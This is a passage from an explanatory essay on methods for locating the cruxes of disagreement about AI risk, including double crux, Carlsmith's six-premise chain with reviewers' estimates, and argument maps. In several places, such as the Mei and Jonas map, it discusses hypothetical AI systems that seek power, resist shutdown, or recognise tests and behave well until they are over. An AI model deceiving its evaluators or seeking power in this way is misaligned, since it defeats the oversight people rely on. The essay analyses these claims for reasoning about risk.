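The rule is too strict, though, because learning that a crux is false can reverse someone's view without making the conclusion impossible. Suppose the supporter of licensing from earlier is 60% sure that developers can't tell beforehand whether a model will be dangerous. She would be 99% confident in licensing if that were true and 40% confident if it were false. Her overall confidence is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.4, or about 75%. This is higher than her confidence in the crux, yet learning that the crux was false would turn her against licensing.

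Lewis prefers an alternative based on the way very good philosophers argue. Each person gives their strongest considerations. The pair rank these by how much their views depend on each one and how likely discussion is to change anyone's mind about it. They then work down the list, moving on when a topic stops being productive. This sometimes means avoiding a real double crux. For example, two people may disagree about euthanasia because only one is a utilitarian, but neither is likely to abandon a whole moral theory in an evening.

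### What the defenders said

CFAR instructors replied in the discussion under Lewis's essay. Eli Tyre, who had been developing the method, agreed that it was hard to use and that cruxes were often lopsided, but thought that disputes depended on a single consideration more often than people expect. Tyre gave the example of someone who believes that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and trust in science. All of these reasons would become irrelevant if the person found out they were on the moon.

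The same thing can happen with AI risk. Someone may have a dozen reasons for expecting trouble from advanced AI, all of which assume that it will have goals of its own. If she came to see it as a tool without goals, she would lose all twelve reasons. Lewis's objection therefore depends on the considerations being independent. If all four in the numerical example relied on one assumption, giving it up would take her from 80% back to 20%, so the assumption would be a crux.

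Sabien replied that most people don't weigh their evidence so carefully. They often have one reason that accounts for most of their confidence and several others they picked up afterwards. Lewis thought people should be alarmed to discover this about themselves, since well-informed people usually spread their confidence across many considerations. Two people who agree on a crux may both be giving too much weight to the same consideration.

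Another defender said that the method still works when no single consideration is decisive, because people can look for the one that would move them most. Lewis answered that this is just good advice to focus on key considerations and doesn't need a new name. Lewis is probably right, but that matters little when the disagreement is about a probability. Mei and Jonas needed to know which belief would close most of the gap between them, even if it wouldn't reverse anyone's view. If the belief they examined had accounted for 5 points instead of 16, they could have written that down and moved on to the next.

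### Evidence from workshops

Sabien's handbook chapter says that the method had not yet been formally studied. It cites psychological research on defensiveness, including work suggesting that people are more open to unwelcome information when they regard objective thinking as a success. The research supports the exercise's collaborative spirit, but it doesn't show that searching for a shared crux adds anything.

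CFAR collected ratings from 124 workshop participants who had tried the method in pairs for about 20 minutes. On average, they rated the value of their conversations 7.82 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 49% said they had found a double crux. That rate is higher than Lewis's argument would suggest, although participants chose their own disagreements and decided for themselves what counted as a double crux.

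The people who found a double crux rated their conversations at 8.08, compared with 7.56 for those who didn't. The difference was larger between people who had found it easy to think of an interesting disagreement (8.14) and those who had found it hard (7.08). Neither comparison shows what caused the higher ratings, but having an interesting disagreement to discuss may matter more than finding a double crux.

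The closest thing to a controlled test was an informal comparison at one workshop. Two instructors taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what good ones look like. Sabien reported, without giving figures, that the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But Sabien noted that only this group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, which alone might explain the result. The two groups also had different teachers.

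Lewis thought that CFAR should give very little weight to evidence of this kind. Its instructors had invented the method and benefited from good results, and participants who had paid for a workshop had reason to believe it was worthwhile. Outsiders also had few examples to judge. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* observed that the method hadn't spread beyond circles close to CFAR, and a critic complained in *My take on “why isn’t Double Crux getting more uptake”* that there were no clear public examples of anyone using it.

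### Ngo and Pace on AI policy

One public attempt took place in 2018, when Richard Ngo and Ben Pace discussed the value of careers in AI policy and strategy before an audience in Berkeley. Ngo was optimistic about such careers and Pace was pessimistic. According to Ngo, in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, they came nowhere near finding a double crux at the event. After a lot more discussion, they wrote up three claims behind Pace's view:

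- Since the industrial revolution, a few small groups have had a much larger share of the impact than they would have had before.
- People should therefore put serious effort into strategies that usually fail but occasionally succeed enormously.
- AI policy is a bad place to look for such successes or to learn how to achieve them.

Ngo disagreed with all three to some extent. On the first, he accepted that a few companies now win most of the money and users, but doubted that they change the world as much as this suggests, since MySpace would have become the leading social network if Facebook hadn't. He also thought that policy work could have enormous successes, since a single law can have a huge effect and governments will want advice when AI causes a crisis.

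The three claims don't make a double crux, because Ngo had several separate reasons for disagreeing. Near the end of the essay, he suggested a deeper source of the dispute. He thought researchers would probably find a technical solution to AI safety, but saw only about a 50% chance that it would get the careful oversight it needed. Pace thought a solution was unlikely, but that people would probably implement one well if they found it.

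The value of a policy career depends partly on the chance of a technical solution, so perhaps Ngo and Pace should have started with that question. Suppose Ngo gives a technical solution a 70% chance and Pace gives it 20% (these figures are invented). Policy work that made good implementation 10 percentage points more likely would then raise the overall chance of success by 7 points in Ngo's view and only 2 in Pace's.

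Neither of them reported changing his mind about policy careers. Ngo did retract a remark that information technology had done little for productivity after a reader pointed to American growth in the 1990s, but his argument didn't depend on that remark. According to a moderator's note under the LessWrong version of Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, Pace had hoped to write a response but had not yet found the time when the site featured the post.

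### The 2021 dialogues

A much longer attempt began in September 2021, when Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky started a series of text conversations about how hard it will be to align AI. Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, is among the best-known pessimists about AI risk. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated, and he and Ngo kept running summaries. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and several others joined later conversations, which ran until November. MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited. Much of the discussion was a search for the beliefs behind the participants' disagreements, though they weren't following CFAR's steps.

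According to MIRI's summary of the series, Yudkowsky argued to Ngo that to prevent any later AI from destroying the world, people would need help from a system powerful enough to search through possible futures and choose actions that lead to a particular result. Soares compared such a system's plans to a laser that must hit a distant target despite fog and mirrors. A plan that corrects for every other obstacle will tend to correct for people trying to shut the system down too.

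Ngo doubted that this picture helped much in predicting how real systems would behave. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written after the first conversations, he observed that AI had solved challenges such as chess with far less general ability than people had expected. He thought narrow systems might similarly become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research. In notes in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader identifies a crux: whether Yudkowsky's abstractions, including an AI that repeatedly improves itself, apply cleanly to the real world.

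This describes the disagreement much better than "Yudkowsky is more pessimistic", but it is hard to turn into a test because two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether an abstraction fits it. When Ngo asked about the language model GPT-3, Yudkowsky conceded that its abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's, but he was far from giving up his pessimism.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the pace of AI progress. Christiano expected AI's impact to grow gradually and fairly predictably as developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky thought AGI would take people by surprise and quickly become able to save or destroy the world. They also disagreed about past progress. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had been.

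Yudkowsky and Christiano then looked for predictions they disagreed on. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double over a four-year period before any catastrophe. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but it was hard to design a bet that could pay Yudkowsky before the world ended. Yudkowsky also suggested that ordinary programmers might earn $10 million a year in the future Christiano predicted, but Christiano didn't expect many to.

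They did find one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano wrote in advance that he would respond to a win for Yudkowsky by raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a sudden leap in AI's abilities) from 30% to 50%.

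These are large updates, but Christiano thought them unlikely. If we treat his chance of a gold medal as exactly 8%, the branch rule implies that his 25% would have fallen only to about 23.7% without one. The medal was a red flag for Christiano, but Yudkowsky hadn't said how either result would change his own view of AI progress. Christiano also said the question had little to do with the deeper dispute, because it tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in and that had almost no trend to extrapolate. He thought other questions would be more relevant, but the two hadn't found one they disagreed on.

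Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when models from Google and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that AI systems had already shown similar ability earlier that year, so the July contest was less informative to someone who had been following AI in the spring. The result was still surprising given Christiano's 2022 forecast.

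By the time Christiano confirmed the outcome, one reader who had followed the bet could no longer remember which views of AI progress it was supposed to test.

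## Breaking the case for catastrophe into a chain of premises

Double crux can show two people where they disagree, but a third person who wants to join in has to start again. A premise chain is easier to share. Someone writes the case for catastrophe as a series of steps, and anyone can then put a probability on each step and compare their answers with other people's. The procedure is as follows:

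1. State the conclusion, with a date and a definition.
2. List the claims that would together lead to it, so that each builds on the ones before.
3. Estimate the probability of the first claim, then estimate each later claim on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true.
4. Multiply the probabilities.

For three claims, the calculation is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

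The formula is exact, so any error comes from the estimates or the choice of claims. But it covers only one route to the conclusion. Multiplying Ana's 30% and 40% from the earlier example gives 12%, which is lower than her overall 15.5% because the chain leaves out the risk in every branch where a claim is false.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The main example for AI risk is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In it, he assesses how likely AI systems are, by 2070, to cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways nobody intended. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not involve extinction.

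| Premise | Estimate, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
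| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

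Carlsmith was unsure about premise 3 because it compares two kinds of difficulty. He expected it to be very hard to give an AI exactly the right objectives. But he thought developers might remove most dangerous tendencies by training against them, and that tests would catch many of the rest unless a system was actively deceiving people. On premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, though he doubted that every developer and government would respond well. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control, though a world that had let things go that far would be in serious trouble.

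He didn't put much weight on the exact figures. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and combining low or high figures for each premise gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had revised. In a reply to a reviewer, he had said he was thinking of raising premise 5, because whatever allowed a trillion dollars of damage might also allow a complete takeover. Doubling that premise's probability to 80% alone would bring the total to 10.3%.

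### Finding the step where two people disagree

Suppose Omar, an invented sceptic, accepts Carlsmith's figures for premises 1, 2 and 6 but gives 10%, 30% and 10% for premises 3, 4 and 5. The product of his six figures is 0.148%, about one thirty-fifth of Carlsmith's.

Dividing this gap among the premises in percentage points would be misleading, because the same disagreement about a premise accounts for a different share of the gap depending on whose estimate changes. If Omar adopted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, his total would rise to 0.59%, closing only 9% of the gap. If Carlsmith adopted Omar's 10% instead, his total would fall to 1.28%, closing 77% of it.

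Ratios don't have this problem. Carlsmith's figure for premise 3 is four times Omar's, so the total changes by a factor of four whichever of them adopts the other's figure. The ratios for the individual premises multiply to give the ratio between the totals. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each premise gets a share of the gap and the shares add up to 100%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Omar | Ratio | Natural logarithm | Share of gap |
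|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 10% | 4 | 1.386 | 39% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 2.17 | 0.773 | 22% |
| 5. Humans lose power | 40% | 10% | 4 | 1.386 | 39% |
| Whole chain | 5.1% | 0.15% | 34.7 | 3.546 | 100% |

Each premise's share of the gap depends on where Carlsmith divided the argument. The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 is arbitrary, and he could have chosen $10 billion. Carlsmith might then have given 80% for premise 4 and 32.5% for premise 5, while Omar gave 75% and 4%. Neither would have changed his mind, since the two premises would still multiply to 26% for Carlsmith and 3% for Omar. But premise 4's share of the gap would fall from 22% to 2%, and premise 5's would rise from 39% to 59%. It is therefore safer to say that 61% of their disagreement is about what happens once people are using dangerous systems than to say which of the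 two premises matters more.

A chain can also be too short to show where people disagree. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Omar and Carlsmith would probably agree on the first premise and learn only that they disagree somewhere within the second.

### How other people filled in the chain

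Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and estimate each premise. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it warned them that the claims were imprecise and asked for rough probabilities. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2021) links to the reviews that reviewers agreed to publish, and he added more until 2023.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put almost the same questions to superforecasters. They answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.

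| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Humans lose power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
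| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
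| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Two other reviewers' estimates are hard to compare with those in the table. Nate Soares used a shorter version of the argument and put the risk above 77%. A second anonymous reviewer put it below 0.001% but may have misunderstood the last premise.

Breaking the case into premises can reveal disagreement between people whose overall estimates match. Wallace and the software engineer both put the risk at about 2%, but Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, while the engineer expected people to learn from early failures before the damage reached a trillion dollars. If premise 1 came true, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. Most of these estimates date from 2021 or 2022, and some reviewers would probably give a higher figure for premise 1 now.

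The reviewers furthest from Carlsmith disagreed with him mainly about premises 3 and 5. By the logarithm method, these two premises account for about 84% of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Thorstad's, and about 70% of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the product of Kokotajlo's figures. Thorstad doubted the general argument that AI systems would tend to seek power and didn't expect any loss of power to be permanent.

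The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their medians for the first four premises imply a 10.4% chance that power-seeking AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagreed with him much more about the last two premises. They gave a 5% chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and a 40% chance that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Premise 5 accounts for 65% of the gap between the products of their six probabilities and his, premise 6 for 27%, and the first four premises combined for 8%.

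Arguing that advanced AI is coming or that alignment is hard would therefore do little to change these forecasters' minds. It would be more useful to discuss why a world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage would or wouldn't regain control. Premise 6 calls for a different discussion because, as Carlsmith points out, it is largely an ethical question, on which forecasters have no special expertise.

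Carlsmith shifted his view only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that their answers were some evidence against his view, because higher numbers from them would have made him more confident in it.

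### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argued that multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages tends to make almost anything look improbable. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. By the time Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

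Yudkowsky identified three mistakes in estimates that multiply probabilities across stages. People estimate later stages without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will bring any product close to zero. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who split the case for doom into five stages, points out that even five stages at 90% each give only 59%.

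The first mistake is hard to avoid even for someone who knows the formula, because each surprising premise that turns out true should change their view of the world. Suppose catastrophe requires four failures in a row, and governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each failure has a 10% chance if they are competent and a 90% chance if they aren't. Estimated separately, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. But the first failure is strong evidence of incompetence, so given the failures before it, the second has an 82% chance, the third 89% and the fourth 90%, which makes the total 33%.

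In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thought that something similar had happened in the report. A person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each step will give probabilities around 50%, which multiply to about 1.6% over six steps and 12.5% over three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these totals, so Soares worried that it reflected the format more than the evidence. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77% for a three-step version and 69% for a six-step version, and he took the difference as a sign that he too had failed to adjust enough.

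Carlsmith anticipated some of this. The report's appendix cuts the argument down to three premises. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But he deliberately kept the estimates consistent with the longer version, and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises, so the match is not good evidence that the argument's length doesn't matter.

Carlsmith's better reply was that some events require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply those probabilities, because treating the prediction as a single step would hide how unlikely it is. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are fairly separate. If a common cause such as incompetent government links several steps, it should become its own premise. Belief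 networks can also represent common causes, and software can now turn Carlsmith's text into one.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen people could be revived. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout. He wanted to see how multiplying a chain of probabilities had performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. That is fair, since one failed election forecast can't show that the method usually gives estimates that are too low.

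A smaller check is to compare the product of people's step probabilities with the overall probability they give directly. The product of Kokotajlo's figures is 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate for all six premises was 1%. In both cases the direct estimate is higher, as Yudkowsky would predict. But there are other possible explanations. Kokotajlo may have counted catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and the product of the superforecasters' medians needn't match the median of their individual products. Most of the other reviewers' overall figures match the product of their steps, so they provide no independent check.

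### Many routes to catastrophe, many conditions for safety

Even if every estimate in a chain is right, the chain gives only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe could also happen without every premise being true. Carlsmith notes that someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, because he thinks almost any story about AI taking power involves most of his premises.

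The addition is much larger if the question covers every kind of AI catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the total risk at about 12%, half of it from routes other than loss of control. Carlsmith estimated only the risk from power-seeking AI, so this doesn't show that his figure is too low.

Soares's deeper objection was that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold, when survival might be that outcome. As an illustration, he listed three conditions for surviving until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith's appendix does restate his argument in terms of survival, but in that version humanity survives if any one premise fails, so the chance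 of avoiding catastrophe is still 95%.

Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland says he would rather ask whether humanity will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That question draws attention to everything that has to go right.

Carlsmith replied that the conclusion of Soares's example depends on whether survival needs all three conditions. People might have less than 20 years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose there is a 22.5% chance that all three conditions hold, and survival is certain if they do. If the chance of survival is still 50% when at least one condition fails, the overall chance is 61%. If it is 90%, the overall chance is 92%. The disagreement is therefore about how likely survival is when at least one condition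 fails, which the 22.5% doesn't measure.

How a probability is stated affects which side seems to need an argument. A 5% risk of disaster sounds alarming, but it is equivalent to 95% confidence that there will be no disaster, which a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* criticized as sounding far too confident.

Long lists can also overstate the risk, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues. If someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If the right figure for each is 2%, that chance is 18%. A useful test is to write the case both ways, once as a list of conditions for catastrophe and once as a list of conditions for survival. Someone whose first list implies a 5% risk of catastrophe and whose second implies 77% has found an inconsistency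 in their own views and should work out which steps are causing it.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) likewise warns against treating the steps as a simple row of barriers. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers of protection relate to each other, someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should estimate a higher risk than they might at first.

### Uncertainty about the steps themselves

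Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that chains make people too worried. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a modified version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed AGI would be invented, had no deadline, and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately told an AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers to each step gave a risk of 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

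Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the question of why we see no aliens:

1. For each step, pick one respondent's answer at random.
2. Multiply the six answers.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and look at the spread of results.

About half the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or more. Low answers pull the result down because the steps are multiplied together, so high answers elsewhere can't cancel them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and summarised the results with a geometric mean of 1.6%.

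The main dispute about *Dissolving AI Risk* was over Bates's use of the geometric mean of odds. In the discussion of the paper, a commenter named Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation, asked readers to imagine that their chance of winning a bet was equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, so they should accept a bet that pays $80 if they win and costs $20 if they lose. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back into a probability gives about 9%, and someone who used that figure would turn down a good bet.

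Ross put the ordinary average of Bates's results at 9.65%, and Bates suggested perhaps 15%. Independent draws should average 18.7%, the product of the averages for each step. All three figures are several times 1.6%, so most of the fall comes from the choice of average. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself reduce the odds at which someone should bet.

Bates replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts, and that the spread mattered more than either average. A government might prepare differently for a risk that is probably tiny but possibly enormous than for one that is certainly moderate. Ross agreed that the spread could matter, but only if it separated possibilities that the safety work under consideration couldn't change. A funder could then ask how much the work would help in each. The same 10% risk can be described as an even chance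 of 1% or 19%, or of 9.9% or 10.1%, depending on how someone chooses to divide it.

The survey was more useful for locating disagreement. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave a total probability of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the full group. About 62% of that gap came from their higher estimates that an AI that had started causing damage would go on to disempower humanity. The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on nearly the same step.

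The random draws also assume that answers to different steps are unrelated. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of four steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 65.6% and 0.01%, which average about 33%. Random mixing produces an average of only 6%, and seven out of eight draws combine answers into a set that neither respondent believes. Bates acknowledged that correlations like this could break the method. They are a concern with Carlsmith's chain because Lifland and Kokotajlo matched or exceeded his figure on all six premises.

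## Drawing the argument as a map

A premise chain gives one line of argument for its conclusion and leaves out people's reasons for accepting or doubting each premise. Thorstad gave Carlsmith's third premise a probability of 0.1%, but readers must consult his written review to learn why. An argument map can include these reasons. It is a diagram in which each claim has its own box, or node, and links show which claims support or count against others.

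### Building a map

1. Write the conclusion as a sentence that someone could deny. "AI risk" is only a topic, while "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" is a claim.
2. Add the reasons for it, with one claim in each node.
3. Look for unstated premises by asking whether someone could accept all the reasons and still reject the conclusion. If so, something is missing.
4. Add objections, and link each one to the particular claim it attacks.
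5. Repeat the process for each new claim. Stop a branch when both sides accept the claim at the end of it, or when they agree on how to check it.

Without the last rule, a map would never end, because people can always ask for another reason. A map for two colleagues can stop sooner than a map for the public, since colleagues take more for granted.

Some premises support a conclusion only in combination. In an example from van Gelder's *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), the conclusion is that mapping helps people build critical thinking skills. One premise is that reasoning is central to critical thinking, and another is that mapping builds reasoning skills. Neither supports the conclusion without the other, so they count as one reason, which fails if either premise is false. A conclusion with several separate reasons can lose one and still have the others.

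### Finding the crux on a map

In the double crux example, Mei and Jonas narrowed their disagreement to whether AI systems can tell tests from real use. The map below starts from Jonas's claim about detection and takes the argument one step further.

| Node | Claim | Link | Mei | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers would catch an AI system working against them before it did serious harm | Conclusion | Rejects | Accepts |
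| 2 | Developers test their systems before release | Supports 1, together with 3 and 4 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 | The tests reveal any system that is working against its developers | Supports 1, together with 2 and 4 (unstated) | Rejects | Accepts |
| 4 | Developers don't release a system that fails the tests | Supports 1, together with 2 and 3 (unstated) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 | Capable systems can recognise a test and behave well until it is over | Attacks 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
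| 6 | Developers can make tests that look exactly like real use | Attacks 5 | Rejects | Accepts |

You can find a possible crux by starting at the conclusion and following the links through the claims the two people disagree about. Mei and Jonas agree on nodes 2 and 4, so the path runs from 1 to 3, then to 5 and 6. If Mei accepted node 6, she would have to give up node 5, which is her only objection to node 3. She already accepts the other two premises, so she would have a complete argument for Jonas's conclusion. If Jonas gave up node 6, he would lose his answer to node 5 and then his only argument for the conclusion. Node 6 is therefore a double crux, at least on this map.

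Now suppose that Mei also rejects node 4, because she expects companies under commercial pressure to release systems that fail. Persuading her about realistic tests would no longer change her conclusion, so node 6 would be a crux for Jonas alone. This is one source of the lopsided cruxes that Lewis and Tyre discussed. Someone whose argument relies on linked premises can be refuted on any one of them, while a critic who rejects several has to be persuaded of them all before accepting the conclusion.

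The tracing also assumes that the map includes all of each person's reasons. If Jonas expects developers to monitor systems after release, he has a separate reason for his conclusion and might keep it even if he changed his mind about node 6. A map can suggest which belief to ask him about, but he still has to say what he would think without that belief.

### The 2019 diagram of alignment hypotheses

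*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019), maps a much larger dispute to help researchers see which beliefs lead them to favour one argument or research programme over another. Many of the map's nodes are hypotheses phrased as questions, and others represent scenarios, arguments or approaches to research. Some arrows are labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", sometimes with a short reason. An arrow means that one node is evidence for another or has some looser relation to it, not that one logically implies the other, and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to follow the arrows blindly.

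One path begins with the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing its goals without limit. The main alternative is a large collection of specialised AI services that together can do what an AGI could. Someone who expects an agent has more reason to think that a catastrophic failure would be very hard to recognise or anticipate, because an agent might deceive people and get around each safeguard. That belief favours research aimed at near proof-level assurance that a system is aligned. Someone who expects services has more reason to think that people can use feedback to correct mistakes as they go. Cottier and Shah considered the question about agents a strong crux between these approaches, though they noted that some people would rather defer it until researchers understand agency better.

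Another path begins with whether current machine-learning methods can reach human-level ability without fundamental changes. Answering yes favours safety research on machine-learning systems, since the results are more likely to apply to AGI. Someone not confident enough to commit to that work may prefer foundational or "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify basic concepts such as intelligence and agency. But someone can answer yes and still choose foundational research if they think alignment requires deep insights that building a capable system does not. Some people work on machine-learning safety while admitting that a change of methods could make much of it irrelevant, because they think the chance of success justifies the work. So the question about machine learning won't be a crux for everyone in either programme.

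Connecting beliefs to research programmes answers a complaint in *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* (2020) that research agendas tend to explain why their problems are solvable but give little justification for choosing them over others.

Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, including the orthogonality thesis (that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal) and the claim that human values are complex. This makes sense for a map for people in the field, but it makes the map less useful with outsiders. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed were new to AI alignment, so their cruxes may lie in premises the map leaves out.

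The diagram also concentrates on AI systems that act against humans, partly because this was what interested its creators. It doesn't cover when AGI might arrive. A reader pointed out that it also leaves out deliberate misuse, and suggested adding the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default. The reply was that this seemed like a real crux. Leaving this question out is surprising, since Shah told AI Impacts that he was optimistic partly because he believed developers would be careful by default.

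### Other kinds of map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project expanded the 2019 diagram, aiming to add probabilities, but most other maps of the AI debate take different approaches. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that matches claims with the works they appear in, including Carlsmith's report. It helps readers find who has made an argument, but it doesn't show which claims a conclusion depends on.

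The AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research group, made a map of opinions on AI safety and ethics that groups similar arguments into clusters. Clustering can organise far more opinions than anyone could by hand. But similar arguments don't always support each other, and "AI systems will resist shutdown" may sit next to "AI systems won't resist shutdown" because both are about the same topic. The clusters show what people are talking about, but someone still has to work out where they disagree.

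On the debate site Kialo, members of the public build a tree with a thesis at the top and arguments for and against it underneath, each with its own arguments for and against. Readers can vote on how much impact an argument has. A tree is easy to read, but a belief that affects several branches has to appear in several places, so readers may not notice that those branches depend on the same belief. The average vote can also hide a crux, because an argument that half the voters consider decisive and half irrelevant may get the same score as one that everybody finds moderately important.

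The EA Crux Project's *Key Debates in AI Safety* gives each debate a page with a main claim, arguments on both sides rated from one to three dots, and a tentative verdict. The project is now called Longterm Wiki, and its creator describes it as something between an official wiki and a personal project. Language models write all of it, mainly through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and a percentage or grade without a citation may be Claude's guess. The wiki is meant to reflect roughly the median view of people in effective altruism who focus on the long-term future, so its verdicts aren't neutral.

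The wiki uses "crux" loosely. It applies the term to whether AI poses an existential risk, which is the ultimate question in most of these debates, and to whether to pause AI development, which is a policy decision. It does not identify anyone whose view would change with the answer to either question. The pages are more useful as a source of candidate arguments that readers can test on themselves or on an opponent.

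### Evidence from teaching

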